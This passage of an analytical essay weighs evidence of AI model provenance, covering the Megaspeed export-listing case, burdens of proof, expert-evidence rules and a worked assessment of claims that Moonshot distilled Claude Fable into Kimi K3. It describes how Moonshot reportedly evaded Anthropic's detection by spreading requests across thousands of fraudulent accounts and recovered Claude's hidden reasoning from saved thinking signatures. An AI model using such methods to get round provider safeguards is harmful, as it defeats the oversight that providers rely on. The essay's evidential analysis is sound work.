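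The rule does not state that any diversion took place, and it names no chips or sites. But *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) quotes another phrase from the filing, that the government had determined the firms "to be acting contrary to" American interests. A reader who saw only that phrase might think Commerce had found a violation, so the narrower, specific reason is the one to cite.

The investigation was already about two years old. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official history. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed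 Alice Huang, its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce paused its own inquiry at that department's request, and nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed by 11 November 2026.

Singapore's police had been investigating separately since February 2025 whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the buyers' declarations. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence connected with those declarations, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning.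 They are still investigating the company and six other people. The ministry complained that Supermicro, the American server supplier, had cooperated little and that American authorities had provided limited help.

The decision about Huang is compatible with the American listing, even if both governments looked at the same shipping records. Singapore was considering whether one person had committed a crime under its law, while Commerce was considering whether a company posed a risk under American rules.

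Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA had "confirmed that there has been no evidence of any violations", as quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The Malaysian ministry replied that it had never cleared the company and was still checking for re-exports, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). On 12 November Megaspeed said it had cooperated with Commerce and had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips, according to Cheong's *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026). The count could show where the chips are now, but the law firm would need older records to show where they were in 2024. Megaspeed did not respond when Liang asked about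 the listing itself.

One of the other six firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied any diversion and promised to use every legal option, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Its legal options are limited because the Export Control Reform Act exempts listing decisions from the law that courts usually apply when they review government agencies.

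Companies can also get onto the list more easily than they can get off it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the committee that decides who is listed adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes one removal, in which BIS took a Chinese firm off the list after receiving commitments to improve export compliance.

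Physical evidence of a chip's origin can also precede a listing. TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B three months before the Bureau of Industry and Security listed Sophgo, the TSMC customer whose design matched the die. The Bureau listed 16 companies in that January 2025 action, partly citing a risk of diversion to Huawei.

### When the accused has to prove innocence

An accuser normally has to prove the claim, but a law can shift that burden to the other side. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that forced labour was used to make any goods produced "wholly or in part" in China's Xinjiang region, or produced by a company on a government list. Customs may not admit the goods unless the importer has followed official guidance, answered all questions fully and shown by clear and convincing evidence that the goods were made without forced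 labour.

An importer can also argue that the presumption doesn't apply because no part of the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company. This is usually easier than proving how workers in a distant factory were treated, though a shirt-maker may have to trace its cotton through several suppliers to the farm.

Chip makers already work under a similar presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. A factory could overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to overcome it for designers based in places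 that need a licence for AI chips, and required overseas data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

An honest chip designer can meet such a test by counting transistors, but an honest model developer would find it much harder to rebut a presumption that its model had learned from an American one. It would have to prove that none of several trillion training tokens came from the American model, even by routes its own staff didn't know about, such as chatbot conversations on web pages. If the rule said "in part" and set no minimum amount, the presumption could cover nearly every recent model.

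Suppose 100 developers are subject to the rule and 10 of them copied another company's answers. If 40% of the 90 honest developers lack good enough records, the rule blocks 36 of them. If one copier gets past the rule with forged records, the rule blocks the other nine. Four out of five of the 45 blocked developers would be honest. Most of those would be universities and small firms, because large companies can afford to save checkpoints and data logs. Anyone who fine-tunes a public base model also has no records of how its maker trained it.

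The argument for a presumption is that only the developer has the training records, so without a presumption a company can gain by keeping no records. A narrower rule could deal with this. The accuser would first have to prove a specific fact, such as large-scale collection through accounts traced to the developer. The developer would then have to open its records to a neutral examiner, but only for models it began training after the rule took effect. A presumption is hardly necessary for lineage, because an examiner who obtains the weights can compare them directly.

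### Would an American court hear the expert?

Agencies can list a company without calling an expert witness. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has required since December 2023 that the side calling an expert show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, the testimony must be based on enough facts, the method must be reliable, and the expert must have applied it reliably to the case.

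Courts judge the method using questions from the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether it can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended this approach from science to technical expertise.

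Weight comparison should do well. Zhu and colleagues' main test has a proven limit on false positives under stated assumptions, and the other side can rerun it. They would probably challenge it on the fourth condition, for instance by asking whether the expert had the right file and used suitable unrelated models.

Tests of outputs are easier to challenge in court. A defence lawyer could point out that *Stemma*'s false positive rate comes from seven model families, and that the paper advises against basing an accusation on a score alone. A judge might still admit the score as supporting evidence.

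Distillation tests would be the hardest to use in court. Rawat and colleagues' threshold did little better than chance for new teachers, and they call their findings on commercial models preliminary. Courts may also exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, under the Supreme Court's decision in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An expert who went from "the student predicts Cedar's text unusually well" to "the defendant collected Cedar's answers through false accounts" would need provider logs to fill that gap.

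Courts can also admit a method but limit what an expert may conclude from it. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a firearms examiner could testify that marks on bullets were consistent with a particular gun, but should not have testified without qualification that the gun had fired them. A judge could similarly let an expert describe a match between Plover and Willow but bar the expert from naming the person who copied the weights.

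A party might try to avoid these questions by submitting only a program's score. Draft Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702's conditions to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. A provenance tool's output would then have to meet the same conditions as expert testimony.

### Whether governments should publish their evidence

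Governments have argued for years about how much evidence should support a public accusation of a cyberattack, where the accuser also tends to have secret evidence and the accused usually denies responsibility. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argues that international law should require a government that publicly blames another state to release enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. No such rule exists, and Eichensehr notes that the United States, Britain and France have resisted one. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed only that accusations against states "should be substantiated".

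Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), focus more on whether a government should speak at all. They argue that more public attribution isn't always better, because it can have bad effects that officials often understand poorly. A government should have a consistent goal and weigh the risks case by case, including how allies and the accused state will react. A government could follow both approaches, using Egloff and Smeets' criteria to decide whether to speak and publishing what Eichensehr asks for when it does.

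Evidence of a model's origin varies widely in how much outsiders can check. Anyone can repeat DePue's search for traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek-V4, so publishing it exposed no informant. An American official told Reuters in February 2026 that the model had been trained on Blackwell chips, but gave outsiders nothing to check. Anthropic's reports fall between the two because they describe patterns in the company's logs but don't include the logs.

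Companies and governments have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. If Anthropic published every signal that exposed a false account, the next buyer would avoid those signals. The logs also contain innocent customers' requests, and a government may need to protect an informant or a prosecution. The Justice Department began its statement on Megaspeed by saying it doesn't typically comment on ongoing investigations.

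The main argument for disclosure is that accusers make mistakes. Because Ko published the similarity figure behind his accusation against Upstage, others could show what was wrong with it, and he apologised within two days. If a government had made the same mistake in a secret file, the mistake might have gone uncorrected for years.

In *Royal Brush Manufacturing v. United States* (2023), Customs had concluded that pencils imported from the Philippines were really Chinese, relying partly on information it had blacked out of the importer's copy. An American appeals court held that the importer had a right to see that information and that an order restricting its use could keep it confidential. The same arrangement would suit provider logs, because the accused developer's lawyers and experts could examine them without publishing them.

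In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, which a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. The UN commentary on Article 49 warns that a state doing this "acts at its peril" if it turns out to be wrong. Besides proving that a private company distilled a model, the accusing state would have to show that the other government directed or controlled the company, or was otherwise responsible, and that the conduct broke an international obligation. Trade restrictions that are lawful anyway, which may include the sanctions American officials threatened against Moonshot AI in 2026, don't need this justification.

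### Error against delay

Waiting also does harm, because nobody can take back a model's answers once another model has learned from them. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to operators linked to Alibaba, or about 640,000 a day, so closing the accounts a week earlier would have prevented about 4.5 million.

In the Megaspeed case, critics thought Commerce waited too long. Cotton (2025), a US senator, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in October 2025 about "yet another case of diversion", thirteen months before the department was ready to allege a risk. Senator Maria Cantwell also challenged the department's handling of the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Bloomberg's figures, cited by Liang, show that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2023 and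 November 2025. If a large share of it went to China, the delay had serious consequences.

If the suspicion is wrong, the listing has seriously harmed seven companies, and not only in their dealings with Americans. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment agency is advising every data centre operator in the country not to host or serve them. The American rule's brief wording about risk has therefore affected their business much as a finding of guilt would have.

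Smaller steps can limit the harm done while waiting for better evidence. Without publicly accusing anyone, a provider that suspects distillation can slow or suspend the accounts, save its logs and ask the developer to preserve its training records. NVIDIA similarly stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. The cutoff couldn't recover chips already delivered or stop every reseller, but it reduced what Megaspeed could obtain while investigators collected evidence, and NVIDIA could easily have reversed it.

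## A worked case: the 2026 accusations against Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

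### What Kratsios claimed

The accusation combines at least seven claims:

- Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale.
- It trained Kimi models on them.
- K3's training data included answers from Fable 5 in particular.
- K3 owes much of its ability to those answers.
- Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300.
- It trained K3 on GB300s in Thailand.
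- It broke American export rules by doing so.

None of these accusations is about lineage. Nobody has publicly accused Moonshot of copying Claude's weights, so a weight comparison wouldn't settle any of them. Kratsios was more careful about the chips than some headlines suggested. He wrote "likely", and he referred to Moonshot's models in general, not to K3.

References to "K3" should also include a date. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) gave 27 July as the date by which K3 should "go public". That presumably meant the weights, since the service was already running. Moonshot could have trained the model further in the twelve days between the launch and that date, so a claim about the published files may not apply to the model it launched.

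### A model that calls itself Claude

K3 sometimes called itself Claude, but this is weak evidence because the name could come from web pages or public datasets. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of silently forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's replies as Kimi's. If that happened, some "Kimi" replies may have named Claude because Claude wrote them.

The same problem affects any output test run through Moonshot's own service. An analyst who compared Kimi with Claude that way in July might have been comparing Claude with itself. Running the published weights on other computers rules this out, but any resemblance could still come from public datasets. Even if Kimi learned the name "Claude" directly from Claude's answers, the name wouldn't show whether those answers came from Fable or an older Claude model.

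### Anthropic's evidence about Moonshot

Anthropic first named Moonshot in February, when it attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to the company. According to Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities*, the exchanges targeted agentic reasoning, coding and computer vision. The disclosure came more than three months before Fable's release, so it can show that Moonshot habitually collected Claude's answers, but not that it collected Fable's.

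The September report attributes over 23 million additional exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, about 250,000 a day. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which would look like ordinary use to anyone checking accounts one at a time.

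Anthropic also describes how Moonshot obtained Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns a "thinking signature", which the service can later use to look up the reasoning behind an answer. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. It also built software to extract reasoning from the saved exchanges for training. This is good evidence that Moonshot intended to train on Claude's answers, and reasoning traces are the most useful part of an answer for a student model. But Anthropic did not publish the logs or name any Kimi model trained on these exchanges.

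The report gives little support to the claim about Fable. The vast majority of the requests relayed in those ten days went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Anthropic says in the introduction that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, but doesn't name the company. In the chapter on Zhipu, another Chinese developer, Anthropic describes how Zhipu tried to target Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up. If that is the one case, Anthropic found no use of Fable in Moonshot's campaign.

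Anthropic published only a selection of what it knew, so it may have left out a Moonshot campaign against Fable. But it had the logs and an interest in exposing any campaign against its best public model. If we assume a 30% chance that it would leave out a real campaign, the lack of any mention in the report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which is modest evidence against the claim.

Fable's safeguards also make it harder to tell which model produced an answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable automatically passes certain distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A buyer could therefore ask for Fable and receive answers from Opus, and an investigator who saw only the buyer's requests might count those answers as Fable data.

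### Was there enough time?

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically to Kratsios. He wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that researchers disagreed about whether the timing was possible. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted that it was.

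Xian's first date is wrong. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable on 9 June, suspended it for everyone on 12 June because of an American export order, and restored it on 1 July. Fable was available for about 17 days before K3's launch, three of them in June. While Fable was offline, Moonshot could have kept working with any answers it had already collected, so the time from the first possible collection to the launch was 36 days.

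Whether 36 days is enough depends on the stage of training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Assume, for illustration, that 50 billion are active for each token, that base training used 15 trillion tokens, and that Moonshot had 2,000 chips running at the 340 trillion operations per second that DeepSeek-V3's figures imply. The usual formula gives

> base training: 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) / (2,000 × 340 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.6 million seconds, or 77 days

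Fine-tuning is far quicker. For 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all, the same formula gives

> fine-tuning: 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ / (2,000 × 340 × 10¹²) ≈ 440 seconds

Even at a tenth of that speed, fine-tuning with ten passes through the answers would take about 12 hours. Collecting 100,000 exchanges at Moonshot's average rate for all Claude models would take less than half a day, though Fable's safeguards and usage limits would probably have slowed it down.

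| Stage of K3's training | Could it have used Fable's answers before 15 July? |
|---|---|
| Base training | Hardly; most or all of it must have come before 9 June |
| Mid-training | Only if it was still running in June |
| Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Preference training | Yes, with Fable writing or ranking answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, in the last weeks, with Fable setting or grading tasks |

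Xian's argument therefore works against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly by distilling Fable, but not against the claim that it added some of Fable's answers near the end. Adding data that late would have been risky, because the team would have had to retest the model just before launch. It would also have left little time for Fable's answers to contribute much.

Other defenders of K3 pointed to its design. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, noted that Moonshot's technical report describes new attention methods and says that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. It quoted Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who called K3 an original architecture built from scratch and not a compressed imitation of another model. The design is a good argument against the idea that distillation produced the whole model, but it doesn't show what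 data K3 was fine-tuned on, because a model with a new architecture can still learn from another model's answers.

The newspaper also argued that copying could not have produced K3's performance, and cited Lambert's praise for the model, which ranked second on one index of AI models and third on another. High scores make it less likely that K3 depended entirely on a teacher, but they are not evidence that it had no teacher.

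### Checking the joint advisory's dates

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported Kratsios, stating that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train K2. This is the strongest public evidence for the Fable claim, since three agencies put their names to it and may have secret sources. But they gave no quantity, date or method for the Fable data. They may also have relied on the same intelligence as Kratsios, so the two statements shouldn't count as independent evidence.

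The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled has some oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download, and it has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one Google model. Every model except Fable dates from 2025 or earlier, and the newest Opus model is from August 2025. The Fable entry may therefore come from a different source than the rest.

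The DeepSeek list has a more serious problem. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later. DeepSeek kept updating both models, however, and the updates explain part of the mismatch:

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Earliest plausible DeepSeek student |
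|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1 on 21 August, barely; more plausibly V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
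| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names OpenAI used. They may mean GPT-4o mini or the small versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

If "R1 and V3 models" includes every later version, DeepSeek could have distilled each model on the list into one of them. The period is still wrong, because nobody could have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, and August, when GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out, barely counts as mid-2025. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, perhaps a list that ran to the end of 2025 under a sentence written for an earlier period.

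The mistake also weakens one of the agencies' arguments. They call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure is for the original V3, and most of the models on the list didn't exist when DeepSeek trained it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have contributed data, in which case the figure would leave out a real cost, but the list makes that omission look much larger than it could have been.

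This doesn't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot, but it means readers shouldn't assume that someone carefully checked every model and date in the advisory, including those in the sentence about Fable and K3.

### The chips

The evidence about hardware is better, because part of it comes from K3's published weights. Unemployment Labs found a trace of the random starting values in those weights, and it matches Blackwell chips. Kimi K2.5, the earlier model behind Cursor's Composer 2, has a Hopper trace, so Moonshot seems to have moved to newer chips between the two models.

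As with DeepSeek-V4, the trace is strong evidence of access to Blackwell chips but only moderate evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on them. It gives no location and doesn't distinguish a GB300 from a GB200.

The public evidence on location consists of Kratsios's post and several press reports about other countries. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, about an eighth of the low end of Unemployment Labs' estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The documents don't corroborate the claim about Thailand because they concern a different chip and a different country.

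Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot also looked for computing in Europe, mainly to run models, though it asked about training clusters as well. These reports make it more believable that Moonshot rented chips in Thailand, but they describe what the company did or wanted months after it had trained K3.

Whether Moonshot broke the law depends on whether it "acquired" the GB300 servers or only "accessed" them, to use Kratsios's two verbs. The United States bars the sale of GB300s to Chinese firms, so buying the servers could have been a violation. But as late as 6 November, American law didn't restrict cloud providers from selling computing to Chinese companies, as Hess (2026) noted in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. If a Thai company lawfully owned the chips and Moonshot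 rented them, Kratsios could be right that Moonshot used GB300s but wrong that it broke the law. Sales records and the rental contract could settle this, but neither is public.

### A finding for each claim

The Fable claim is the hardest to assess. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that at least some of Fable's answers went into K3, given Moonshot's habits and the short time available. The analyst might assign a combined likelihood ratio of 3 to Kratsios's statement and the advisory, since they are official and specific but may share a source, and a ratio of about 0.3 to Anthropic's silence. The resulting odds are 1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, or a probability of about 47%. All three inputs are guesses, and an analyst who trusts the agencies more could reasonably reach 70%.

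The table uses the intelligence terms for probability and confidence introduced earlier.

| Claim | Probability | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale | Very likely | Moderate | Detailed logs, but only Anthropic has them |
| It trained Kimi models on them | Likely | Moderate | Software for extracting reasoning; no training records |
| K3's data included some of Fable's answers | Roughly even chance | Low | Official statements against a short window and Anthropic's account |
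| K3 owes much of its ability to Fable | Very unlikely | Moderate | Base training was almost certainly over, or nearly so, before Fable's release |
| Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips | Almost certain | High | Trace in the published weights, which anyone can check |
| It trained K3 on GB300s in Thailand | Roughly even chance | Low | One official's statement; the trace fits but gives no location |
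| It broke American export rules by doing so | Not graded | – | Depends on who owned the servers |

Several of these could change quickly, for example if Moonshot gave a neutral examiner a copy of K3's weights saved before 9 June, when Fable wasn't yet public. The examiner could use it as the reference in a distillation test, with Fable, Opus 4.8 and other possible teachers as candidates. It would be a far better reference than K2, which differs from K3 in its entire base training.

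Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, as Chow noted. Researchers quoted by Shen called the accusations "political" and "reckless", and argued that a model's output isn't under copyright. The copyright argument is an objection to the word "theft" and doesn't affect whether Moonshot used Fable's outputs.

### Threatened sanctions and new chip rules

The threats came much faster than the evidence. Science and Technology Daily reported that within hours of Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to respond to Chinese distillation with sanctions and additions to the Entity List. A listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a risk, so the government wouldn't have to prove that K3 was trained on Fable's answers.

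In the autumn, the US government closed the gap in the law on rented chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November uses licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell computing in Indonesia the week the US government announced the rule, The Information reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

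People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the time between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. That suggests Moonshot depends heavily on chips abroad, which fits Kratsios's account of the hardware better than it fits Moonshot's public statements. The same article reports that safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. If so, at least one Chinese developer was relying on American models' answers, though this isn't evidence about Moonshot.

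The new rule applies to Chinese companies in general, whether or not they distilled anything. Commerce could therefore restrict Moonshot's computing without deciding whether Kratsios was right about K3.
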